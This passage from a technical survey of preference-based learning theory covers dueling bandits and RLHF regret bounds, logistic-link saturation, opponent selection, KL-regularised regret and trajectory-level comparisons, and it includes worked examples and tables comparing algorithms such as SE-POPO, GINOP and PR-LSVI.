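$$r(a^*) - r(a) \;\le\; \hat\theta^\top(\phi(a^*) - \phi(a)) + w(a^*,a) \;\le\; \hat\theta^\top(\phi(b) - \phi(a)) + w(b,a) \;\le\; w(b,a).$$

The second step holds because $b$ has the highest optimistic value, and the third because $a$ has the highest estimated reward. By a similar argument, $b$ falls short of the best option by at most $2w(b,a)$, so the average regret of the round is at most $1.5\,w(b,a)$. The learner therefore has high regret only in rounds where it is uncertain about the pair it shows.

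The uncertainty can't stay large for long, because each comparison adds to $V$ in the direction where the pair differed. The sum of $z_t^\top V^{-1} z_t$ over all rounds is at most of order $d \log T$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the square roots of these terms is at most of order $\sqrt{dT \log T}$. Multiplying by the remaining factors of $w$ gives a total regret of order $\kappa\, d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

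*Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) reached this rate with a different rule, which keeps every option that could still be the best and compares the two whose reward gap is most uncertain. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) extended the theory to other known link functions. Its algorithm, CoLSTIM, adds random noise to the estimated rewards to choose the first option, then picks that option's strongest competitor. In simulations with 50 options and 10 features, CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds to choose all its pairs, compared with about 160 for Saha's rule, and had much lower regret. It still did better than the other algorithms when it assumed Gaussian noise and the true noise was Gumbel.

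The theorem behind CoLSTIM requires a long initial phase of random comparisons. With 10 features and a million rounds, the required phase can exceed four million rounds, while the simulations used 500. The algorithm's good results in simulation therefore come from settings that the theorem doesn't cover.

Bengs and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat order $d\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, even for weak regret, if every feature can range from $-1$ to $1$. So the upper bound already has the best possible dependence on $d$ and $T$, and only its dependence on $\kappa$ is left to improve.

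### What saturation costs

For the logistic link, $1/\sigma'(g) = e^g + 2 + e^{-g}$ at a reward gap of $g$. The table's last column shows how many duels between the same two options the learner needs to estimate their gap with a standard error of 0.5.

| Reward gap | Better option wins | $1/\sigma'$ | Duels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
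| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

A regret bound of $\kappa d \sqrt{T}$ applies the factor $\kappa$ for the worst possible pair to every round, even if the learner rarely shows such a pair. But some popular ways of collecting data keep producing these pairs. For example, a developer might compare each new answer with one from the reference policy. Suppose the reference answer has a reward of 0 and two candidates have rewards of 10 and 8. The weaker candidate loses to the reference about once in 3,000 duels and the stronger one about once in 22,000, so the learner needs thousands of duels to see any difference between them. If it compares the candidates directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and about 13 duels are enough to tell them apart.

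Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used an example like this to prove a lower bound. If the reference policy nearly always gives the poor answer, an algorithm that keeps drawing its second answer from that policy can fall short by at least 0.01 in every round, with probability at least 1/64. This can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range and is about 11,000 for a range of 10.

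Drawing both answers from the current policy can also fail. In another of their examples, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. An optimistic algorithm measures its uncertainty relative to the good answer, so it concentrates on the two bad ones, whose gaps to the good answer are uncertain. It then compares the bad answers with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, it continues this way for a number of rounds exponential in the reward range divided by $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. To fix this, Li and Yan compare an answer from the newest policy with one from the policy before it, and measure uncertainty relative to the newest policy.

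### Raising the standard of the opponent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, also replace the weak opponent, but less often. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, pairs each answer from the current policy with one from an opponent that stays fixed throughout each interval. At the end of the interval, the average of that interval's policies becomes the next opponent.

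The learner chooses its reward function by balancing the fit to past comparisons against an exploration bonus:

$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_r \Big\{ -\mathcal{L}_t(r) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))\big] \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, $a$ comes from the policy that is optimal for $r$, and $b$ comes from the opponent. Earlier algorithms used the policy's predicted reward as the bonus, which comparisons barely constrain once the link is flat. SE-POPO uses its predicted win rate against the opponent, which is what comparisons measure directly. This makes it possible to control the *preference regret*, the difference between the win rates of the best policy and the learner's policy against the same opponent.

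Chen and colleagues then use a lemma to convert the difference in win rates into a difference in reward. If an answer $a$ is at most 1 better than the opponent's answer $b$, then

$$r(a^*) - r(a) \;\le\; 40B\,\big[P(a^* \succ b) - P(a \succ b)\big].$$

The condition means that $a$ beats $b$ at most 73% of the time, so a much better answer can still have a noticeably higher win rate against $b$. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 10 and the opponent has a reward of 0. An answer with a reward of 1 has a win rate 27 percentage points below the best answer's, and its reward shortfall is about 33 times that difference. For an answer with a reward of 8, the win rate is 0.03 points below the best answer's, and the shortfall is about 6,900 times the difference.

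The second case is the reason for updating the opponent. Even against a weak opponent, the learner can find a policy that wins most of the time, and such a policy is better by some constant amount. Using it as the next opponent moves the comparisons up the reward scale, and about $2B$ intervals are enough to reach the top. The number of comparisons needed for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is of order

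$$\frac{d\,(2B)^7 \log N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions.

The seventh power is still large. A regret of $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ corresponds to a sample complexity with a factor of $\kappa^2$. At a reward range of 10, $\kappa^2$ is about 490 million and $(2B)^7$ is 10 million, but at a range of 5, $\kappa^2$ is smaller, at about 23,000 compared with 78,000 for $(2B)^7$. The main theorem also assumes that the preference probabilities are linear in $d$ features of the pair, which differs from assuming linear rewards, and that the KL penalty shrinks to zero as the number of rounds increases.

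In practice, SE-POPO adds one term to the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using another reward model in place of human annotators. They compared SE-POPO with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and with XPO, which has a reward bonus.

| Measure | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
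| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |

The gains are consistent but small, except on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a different model judges the answers. Another experiment tests the theory more directly by varying the source of the answers in each pair during DPO training. After three iterations, the win rate against the initial model was 91.2% when both answers came from the latest policy and 89.4% when one came from the latest policy and the other from the initial model. In the latter case, the distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third iterations, as one would expect if the comparisons had become uninformative.

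### Rewards that aren't linear

For a linear reward, $d$ limits how often the learner's predictions can be badly wrong. The *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, extends this limit to other classes of functions. A new pair is independent of the earlier ones if two reward functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but differ noticeably on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of those before it.

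The eluder dimension is about $d$ for linear rewards, up to a logarithmic factor. It grows in proportion to $K$ if exactly one of $K$ options has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and the features give no hint which one it is, because comparing two options then reveals almost nothing about the rest. A flexible class of reward functions therefore helps only if functions that agree on the options the learner has tried can't differ much on the others.

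The original definition measures disagreement with squared errors, so an error at a reward gap of 10 counts the same as one at a gap of 0. For logistic models, a dimension that covers the whole class has to grow with $\kappa$, so two 2026 papers replaced it with local versions.

### Keeping the exponential factor out of the main term

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, start from the fact that the best possible duel compares the best option with itself or an equally good one. The reward gap in that duel is zero, which is where the link function is steepest. A learner that is doing well should therefore make mostly informative comparisons, with saturated ones limited to its early mistakes.

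Their algorithm, SI-CDB, first picks the option $a$ with the highest reward under the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r$. It then searches over all options $b$ and all reward functions $r$ in the confidence set for the highest value of

$$\hat r(b) + 2\Big\{\big[r(b) - r(a)\big] - \big[\hat r(b) - \hat r(a)\big]\Big\}.$$

An opponent's score is its estimated reward plus twice the amount by which that estimate could be too low relative to $a$. Suppose three opponents have estimated rewards of 4.8, 4 and 0, and the estimates could be too low by 0.1, 1 and 2. Their scores are 5, 6 and 4. SI-CDB picks the second, which is promising and uncertain, over the third, which is more uncertain but probably bad.

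With this rule, the combined shortfall of both options is at most $e_1 + 2e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors that $\hat r$ and the chosen $r$ make about the gap between $a$ and $b$. The proof then divides the rounds at a threshold $u$:

- If both errors are at most $u$, the combined shortfall is at most $3u$. The true gap between the options is then at most $3u$ and the estimated gaps at most $4u$, so the slope of the link is at least $\sigma'(4u)$, however large $B$ is.
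- If either error exceeds $u$, the pair may be saturated. The number of such rounds can be exponential in $B$, but it grows only logarithmically with $T$.

This argument holds only if both options are good. If just $a$ were good, $b$ could be so bad that the comparison would be saturated.

For linear rewards, the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{BT} + d^2B^2/\sigma'(2B)^2$, up to logarithms. The exponential factor no longer multiplies $\sqrt{T}$, but it can make the second term very large. With 10 features, $B = 1$ and constants ignored, the second term is larger than the first until about round 820,000. With $B = 5$, the second term is about $10^{12}$, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic number of comparisons.

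Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, reduce the second term. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair of options with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus uncertainty about the gap between them. The gap between an option and itself is known to be zero, so the rule favours pairs of different options early on. Their analysis weights each error by the slope of the link at the true gap. For linear rewards, this gives a regret of order $d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$. With 10 features, the second term is about 9,500 for $B = 1$ and 22 million for $B = 5$.

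Ben Yahmed and colleagues criticise the local dimension that SI-CDB uses because, in earlier work, it did not control regret in the early rounds, which for some models grew in proportion to $T$. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by counting those rounds separately. Both algorithms require a lot of computation for general reward classes because they search over all plausible functions in every round. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than most of the algorithms it was compared with, and about the same regret as a phased algorithm that also avoids $\kappa$.

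The guarantees in this section measure different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable:

| Algorithm | What the guarantee limits | Rate, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Saha; Bengs and colleagues | Average reward shortfall of the two options | $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ |
| SE-POPO | Reward shortfall of the final policy | $d(2B)^7 \log N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons |
| SI-CDB | Sum of the two options' reward shortfalls | $d\sqrt{BT} + d^2B^2\kappa^2$ |
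| GINOP | Average reward shortfall of the two options | $d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$ |

The sum is twice the average, so the choice between them matters little. The difference from SE-POPO matters more, because SE-POPO's guarantee doesn't count how bad the opponent's answers are during learning. That suits a developer who pays annotators, but not a service that shows both answers to its users. Zhang and colleagues write that Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by using preference regret. This is true of the procedure within each interval, but the final guarantee is about the reward itself.

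### Logarithmic regret with a KL penalty

If the goal is the KL-regularised objective from the standard RLHF pipeline, and regret is the shortfall in that objective, it can grow as slowly as $\log T$. Suppose the learner uses the policy that is optimal for its estimate $\hat r$, and let $\delta = r - \hat r$ be the error. For small errors, the shortfall is approximately

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi^*}\big(\delta(x,a)\big),$$

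averaged over prompts. The shortfall depends on the square of the error because the penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, and any smooth objective is flat at its maximum. A constant error doesn't affect the variance, so the learner needs only the reward gaps.

After $t$ informative comparisons, the squared error is about $C/t$ for some constant $C$, which adds up to about $C\log T$ over $T$ rounds. Without the penalty, the learner may switch abruptly from one answer to another, and its shortfall can be proportional to the error itself. That error is about $\sqrt{C/t}$, which adds up to about $2\sqrt{CT}$.

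The constants are easy to work out for a single prompt with two answers that the reference policy gives equally often. Let the reward gap be $g$, and let both answers in each duel come from the current policy. Once the estimate is accurate, the total regret grows as

$$\frac{\log T}{4\beta\,\sigma'(g)}.$$

For $g = 1$ and a million rounds, this is about 18 at $\beta = 1$ and 176 at $\beta = 0.1$. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy gives the better answer so reliably that the two answers differ in only about one round in 11,000. The learner gets no information from rounds where the answers are the same, so the logarithmic rate takes a long time to appear.

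*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner can achieve logarithmic regret by acting on its current estimate, without an exploration bonus. This holds both under Bradley–Terry and under general preferences, where the objective becomes a regularised game. It works because the penalty keeps every candidate policy within a bounded ratio of the reference policy, so any answer the reference policy can give keeps a positive probability. If rewards lie in $[-B, B]$, the ratio is at most $e^{2B/\beta}$. For $B = 1$, that is about 7 at $\beta = 1$ but about 490 million at $\beta = 0.1$. In the paper's experiments, greedy sampling did about as well as more elaborate methods.

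Li and Yan's guarantee avoids this exponential dependence but has a slower rate. For a single prompt with finitely many answers, they bound the penalised regret by order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. This is $T^{2/3}$ at $\beta = 1$ and close to $\sqrt{T}$ when $\beta$ is 0.01 to 0.02, the values they report for InstructGPT. The bound's other factors are only polynomial, so it could still be the better guarantee for a realistic number of rounds.

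None of this contradicts the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bounds, because those bounds concern the reward without the penalty. In the example with $g = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the optimal penalised policy still gives the worse answer 27% of the time. Its regret is zero when the penalty is counted, but over a million rounds it earns about 269,000 less reward, before the penalty, than always giving the better answer would.

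A learner could shrink this loss by choosing a smaller $\beta$, but then the logarithmic term would grow. Suppose the penalised regret is $C\log T/\beta$ and the penalty adds a loss of at most $\beta L$ per round, where $L$ depends on how rarely the reference policy gives the best answer. The regret for the unpenalised goal is then at most $C \log T/\beta + \beta L T$. This bound is smallest when $\beta = \sqrt{C \log T/(LT)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{CLT\log T}$, so it again grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

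### When no reward in the class is right

These guarantees assume that the true reward belongs to the class the learner searches. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, although their learner receives numeric rewards instead of comparisons. They measure misspecification by $\zeta$, the largest error that the best function in the class makes on any context and action. Their regret bound has an additional term that depends on $\zeta$ and vanishes when the class contains the true reward. The algorithm needs the value of $\zeta$ in advance to set its exploration bonus.

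The variance formula shows roughly how much misspecification can increase regret. If a learner found a reward function whose error never exceeds $\zeta$, the penalised shortfall would be at most $\zeta^2/(2\beta)$ per round. For $\zeta = \beta = 0.1$ this is 0.05, whereas without the penalty the same error could cause a shortfall of up to 0.2. But the shortfall recurs in every round, so the regret grows in proportion to $T$ however many labels the learner collects. A learner that uses comparisons might not even find the function with the smallest error, because the fitted reward also depends on which pairs people compare.

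### Asking only when the answer matters

So far the learner has requested a label in every round. Labels are expensive, and InstructGPT's training used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), the learner decides whether to request a label.

AURORA keeps every preference function that is consistent with the answers so far and lists the best option under each one for the current context. If only one option is listed, the algorithm selects it for both sides of the pair and requests no comparison. Otherwise it picks two of the listed options and requests a comparison. It samples these uniformly at first. Once its estimated regret is high enough, it shifts towards the options that look best, using a method based on *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling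 Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2022).

If the best option leads every rival by at least $\Delta$ in every context, the number of queries is of order $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ is now the eluder dimension, and grows only logarithmically with $T$. For $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this suggests about 10,000 labels in a million rounds, but the full bound also contains a factor of $K^3$. With ten options, it exceeds a million and so guarantees no saving. Sekhari and colleagues proved that when $\Delta$ is as small as about $\sqrt{K/T}$, an algorithm with the best worst-case regret may have to request labels in a constant fraction of all rounds.

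Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. Zhang and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that choosing queries adaptively can get more out of each label. Saturation of the logistic link affects these savings too. AURORA's guarantee covers preference gaps between $-1$ and $1$, where the link is still steep, and its query bound contains powers of $1/\sigma'$ up to the sixth, which is already about 17,000 at a gap of 1.

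## Comparing whole trajectories

A linear reward works for whole trajectories almost as it does for single answers. In each round the learner runs two policies, $\pi_t$ and $\pi_t'$, from the same starting state and finds out which of the resulting trajectories, $\tau$ or $\tau'$, a person prefers. It never sees a reward. If the reward of a step is $\theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, the features of the steps add up to $\phi(\tau) = \sum_h \phi(s_h, a_h)$, and

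$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(\theta^\top [\phi(\tau) - \phi(\tau')]\big).$$

With finitely many states and actions, $\phi(\tau)$ can simply count how often the trajectory takes each action in each state, and $\theta$ then lists one reward for each state-action pair. The regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ V^* - \tfrac12\big(V^{\pi_t} + V^{\pi_t'}\big) \Big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ and $V^*$ is the highest value any policy can reach.

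The learner picks policies, and chance partly determines the trajectories, so it can't choose exactly what to compare as it could in a bandit. It usually also has to learn the transitions, and it has far more candidates to consider. With only ten states, two actions and five steps, there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{15}$.

Long trajectories also make saturation worse. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as $H$, so under the Bradley–Terry model $\kappa$ grows exponentially with $H$.

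### Which step earned the preference

Suppose a courier robot takes either the main road or a back street, then leaves the parcel on the doorstep or with a neighbour. The main road is worth 1 more than the back street, and the doorstep is worth 0.5 more than the neighbour.

| Trajectory | Compared with | Gap | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, doorstep | Back street, doorstep | 1 | 73% |
| Main road, doorstep | Main road, neighbour | 0.5 | 62% |
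| Main road, doorstep | Back street, neighbour | 1.5 | 82% |

A trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, so any two of these win rates determine both gaps. The person never says which step mattered, but the learner can work it out from pairs of trajectories that differ in different ways, a process called *credit assignment*.

It fails if the learner makes only the comparison in the last row. The data then determine the sum of the two gaps, 1.5, but not how much each step contributes. A regression that penalizes large weights splits the sum equally, giving 0.75 to each step. The robot still makes both choices correctly here. But gaps of 2 and −0.5 would produce the same data, and the robot would then keep using the doorstep when it should go to the neighbour.

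The learner can find out how the difference splits between the two gaps by trying the main road with the neighbour. If the environment rules out that combination, no comparison can reveal the split, but no policy can separate the two choices either, so the split doesn't matter. Comparisons also can't detect a constant added to every first-step reward, but it raises all totals equally and so doesn't change which policy is best. Of the four rewards in the example, the learner can recover only two gaps, which are all it needs to find the best policy.

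### A guarantee in the limit

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built the first preference-based reinforcement learning algorithm with a regret guarantee around this kind of regression. They assume a linear link. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the visit counts of the two trajectories in round $i$, and let $y_i$ be $\tfrac12$ if the first trajectory won and $-\tfrac12$ if it lost. The algorithm keeps a Gaussian distribution over the step rewards, centred at

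$$\hat r = M^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top,$$

and a separate distribution over the transitions. In each round it draws two complete guesses about the environment, computes the best policy for each by value iteration (which works backwards from the last step), and has a person compare the results.

The random draws lead the learner to the comparisons it lacks. After many comparisons like the one in the courier table's last row, the distribution is narrow for the sum of the two gaps but wide for their difference. Eventually a draw will have gaps such as 2 and −0.5. The best policy for that draw takes the main road and goes to the neighbour, which is the missing combination.

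For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret averaged over the prior grows as $S\sqrt{AHT\log A}$. This guarantee holds only in the limit of large $T$, because the proof lets the estimated transitions converge first and does not bound how long that takes. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues warn that it could take time exponential in $H$.

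In simulations, Dueling Posterior Sampling was competitive with an algorithm that received the numeric reward of every step. On a six-state problem with a small reward nearby and a large one further away, most versions of Dueling Posterior Sampling did better with moderately noisy preferences than with nearly noiseless ones, because the nearly noiseless preferences made it harder to stop pursuing the small reward.

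### Winning comparisons without being the better policy

In 2020 Xu and colleagues gave the first guarantee for a finite number of comparisons. They first noted that, unlike in duels between fixed options, the policy with the higher expected reward can lose most comparisons. Suppose one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected reward, but if people always choose the trajectory with the higher total, it loses nine comparisons out of ten. With such noiseless choices, three policies can even beat each other in a cycle, although each has a definite value.

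Noise in people's choices can restore the correct order. Under the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards, the risky policy wins 52% of the time. But if every reward is a hundred times larger relative to the noise, it wins only 34%, because the win probability levels off near 1 no matter how much better its rare success is. A linear link avoids this problem because the average win rate then depends only on the difference in value between the two policies.

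Xu and colleagues therefore make an assumption about policies instead of individual trajectories. Starting from any state, the better policy's win rate must exceed one half by at least a constant times the difference in value. Their algorithm, PEPS, then works backwards from the last step:

1. Pick a state and invent a reward of 1 for reaching it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses this reward to learn how to get there.
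2. On reaching the state, try one action and follow the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. On the next visit, try another action and continue in the same way.
3. Have a person compare the two partial trajectories, and pass the answer to a dueling bandit algorithm that treats the actions as its options.

Comparing two partial trajectories avoids credit assignment when both start in the same state and follow the same policy after the first action. Any systematic difference between them then comes from that action.

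If values are at most 1 and the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, PEPS finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound is of order $SA/\varepsilon^2$. For a robot that crosses a four-by-four grid in six moves with two actions per square, the upper bound is about 115,000 comparisons at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In simulations on a grid of this size with nearly noiseless choices, PEPS almost always found the exact best policy within 120 episodes, so the bound is very pessimistic for small problems.

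### Choosing policies efficiently

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) instead bounds the regret for the logistic link. Its trajectory features don't have to be sums over steps, so a feature could describe how smooth a robot's whole path was. The best action may then depend on everything that happened earlier. The algorithm applies Saha's rule for contextual bandits to whole policies. Among the policies that could still be the best, it runs the two whose expected features differ in the most uncertain direction. If the learner knows the transitions, the regret is of order $\kappa d \sqrt{T}$ and doesn't depend on the number of states.

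Nobody knows how to run this algorithm efficiently, even with finitely many states. Value iteration can maximise a sum of step rewards because it can choose each action without knowing what came before. It can't do the same for the uncertainty about a total reward, which isn't the sum of the uncertainties about each step. In the courier example, the learner may know the combined gap almost exactly while knowing neither gap on its own. Checking the policies one at a time isn't practical either, because there are far too many of them.

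Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, solved this problem by replacing the search for uncertainty with random noise. They assume a *linear MDP*, in which both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, fits $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood and then draws

$$\bar\theta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\; \nu^2 \Sigma^{-1}\big), \qquad \Sigma = I + \sum_i \big(\phi(\tau_i) - \phi(\tau_i')\big)\big(\phi(\tau_i) - \phi(\tau_i')\big)^\top,$$

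where $\nu$ sets the amount of noise. The draw is a single set of weights, so it gives every step an ordinary reward, and value iteration works again. The noise still reflects what the learner knows about whole trajectories, because $\Sigma$ records trajectory differences. In the courier example, the split between the two steps would vary widely from draw to draw, while their sum would hardly change.

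The algorithm adds similar noise to its estimates of future rewards. It then compares the resulting policy with the previous round's policy, which doesn't depend on the new noise, and the proof relies on this independence. The proof bounds only errors in the reward difference between two trajectories, because comparisons can't guarantee an accurate reward for each step.

Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI also avoids unnecessary comparisons. It requests one only if estimates of the gap between the trajectories from two random draws of the weights differ by more than a threshold $u$, on average. With $u = T^{-b}$ for some $b$ up to one half, the regret grows as $T^{1-b}$ and the number of comparisons as $T^{2b}$. If we ignore all other factors, a million rounds with $b = 1/2$ give a regret of 1,000 and a comparison in every round. With $b = 1/4$, the regret is about 32,000 and 1,000 comparisons suffice.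 A lower bound from Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in $T$.

The other factors in the regret bound are enormous, however. One term, $d^{17/2} H^{11/2} (\kappa + B^2)^{3/2}$, doesn't depend on $T$ and is at least $4 \times 10^{15}$ for ten features and five steps, although the regret of both policies together can't exceed 10 million in a million rounds. The theorem shows that an efficient algorithm can learn at the right rate, but it doesn't predict how many rounds a real task would take.

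| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Guarantee, up to logarithms | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling Posterior Sampling | Finite states, linear link | Regret $S\sqrt{AHT}$, in the limit and averaged over the prior | Two value iterations per round |
| PEPS | Finite states, win rates that track values, strong transitivity | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | Polynomial, with an efficient dueling bandit algorithm |
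| Dueling RL, unknown transitions | Finite states, logistic link | Regret $\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$ | Search over all policies |
| PR-LSVI | Linear MDP, known link | Regret $d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt{(\kappa + B^2)T}$ for large $T$ and small $u$ | Polynomial for the logistic link |

For nonlinear problems, Wu and Sun propose a method that samples both the transitions and the reward from their posterior distributions. Its guarantee holds on average over the prior, and computing the posteriors is the bottleneck.

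### Turning preferences back into rewards

Researchers have designed many algorithms for numeric rewards, and it would save effort to reuse them. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed in 2023 how to do this with an interface that sits between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface first runs a random policy once and saves the result as a baseline trajectory $\tau_0$. It also keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface does the following:

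1. If all the reward functions in the set roughly agree on $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$, return that value without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise, have people compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. Convert the win rate into a reward gap with the inverse of the link function, return the gap, and remove the reward functions that no longer fit.

Every returned reward is too low by the same amount, $r(\tau_0)$, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. The rewards also contain small errors, which the algorithm must tolerate. This is easy with finitely many states, because errors of $\varepsilon/H$ per step add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

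In the courier example, let the baseline be the back street with the neighbour. People compare it with the main road and the neighbour, and then with the back street and the doorstep. Adding the two gaps gives the reward of the main road with the doorstep, so people don't need to label that trajectory. Ten such choices in a row would give 1,024 possible trajectories, but labels for ten of them would determine the rest. Each label would have to be more accurate, since the errors add up.

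This is why the number of comparisons can be far smaller than the number of episodes. The algorithm may need many episodes to learn how the environment responds to its actions, but those episodes don't require new labels once the interface can predict the reward. For a reward class with eluder dimension $d$, about $d$ trajectories need labels, each label takes about $\kappa^2 d/g^2$ comparisons, and the total is therefore of order

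$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{g^2},$$

where $g$ is the error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate. The number of episodes doesn't appear in the formula, except through $g$, and is the same as with numeric rewards.

The saving depends on the reward being simple. Ignoring constants, in an example with 10,000 states, ten actions, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an efficient algorithm needs about 10 billion episodes. If people compare single steps, $\kappa$ is about 5, and the interface needs about 6.5 million comparisons when the reward is linear in five features. If every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, the bound on comparisons rises to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, far more than the number of episodes.

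Comparing whole trajectories of ten steps would raise $\kappa^2$ from 26 to about 490 million. A fixed baseline makes the problem worse in practice, because a random policy usually does badly, so comparisons against it are as uninformative as comparisons against a weak reference policy. Repeated comparisons of the same pair must also be independent, but one person who sees a pair a thousand times would probably keep giving the same answer. The reduction also requires a known link function with a slope bounded away from zero, and Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify without these conditions.

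### Rewards with infinitely many features

A linear MDP may need as many features as there are states. Kernel methods are more flexible. A *kernel* measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and under the model, similar pairs have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. This is a linear model with infinitely many features, where the weight of the $j$-th feature falls at least as fast as $j^{-\beta_p}$. A larger $\beta_p$ means a smoother and easier problem. For the widely used Matérn kernels, $\beta_p = 1 + 2\nu/d$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness and $d$ is here the number of inputs that describe a state and action.

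Pavlovic and colleagues designed an algorithm for this model called PROSTO. In each round it does the following:

1. Fit the reward by logistic regression on the differences in summed features, with a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights.
2. Draw two random functions from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), with more variation in directions that past comparisons have left uncertain.
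3. Add each random function to the fitted reward, and use value iteration to compute a policy from each sum. A separate bonus encourages exploration of uncertain transitions.
4. Run the two policies and have a person compare their trajectories.

The noise serves the same purpose as in PR-LSVI. A fixed bonus for exploring an uncertain trajectory depends on the whole trajectory, which the learner cannot know in advance when transitions are random. A random function instead assigns a bonus to each step in advance, and these bonuses add up correctly along whatever trajectory occurs.

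The penalty matters more than in a finite linear model. Value iteration uses its own estimates of future rewards as data, so the confidence bounds must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. With infinitely many features, the number of distinguishable value functions can grow so fast that the bounds become useless. PROSTO therefore increases $\lambda$ as $T^{2/(\beta_p + 1)}$, which keeps the estimates small but adds some bias. For $\beta_p = 3$ and a million rounds, the penalty is about 1,000, ignoring other factors.

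With high probability, the regret is at most of order

$$\kappa \max\Big( H^{5/2}\, T^{\,1 - \frac{(\beta_p - 1)^2}{2\beta_p(\beta_p + 1)}},\;\; H^3\, T^{\,1 - \frac{\beta_p - 1}{2(\beta_p + 1)}} \Big),$$

up to logarithms. For $\beta_p = 3$, the exponent in the first term is $1 - 4/24 = 5/6$ and the exponent in the second is $1 - 2/8 = 3/4$. The larger one decides the growth rate, so the regret grows as $T^{5/6}$. Over a million rounds that is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

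| $\beta_p$ | Growth of regret | Increase in rounds that cuts the average shortfall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $T^{0.97}$ | $10^{30}$ times |
| 2 | $T^{0.92}$ | $10^{12}$ times |
| 3 | $T^{0.83}$ | $10^{6}$ times |
| 10 | $T^{0.63}$ | about 520 times |

The factors in front are also so large that, with five steps and $\beta_p = 3$, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about $10^{19}$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

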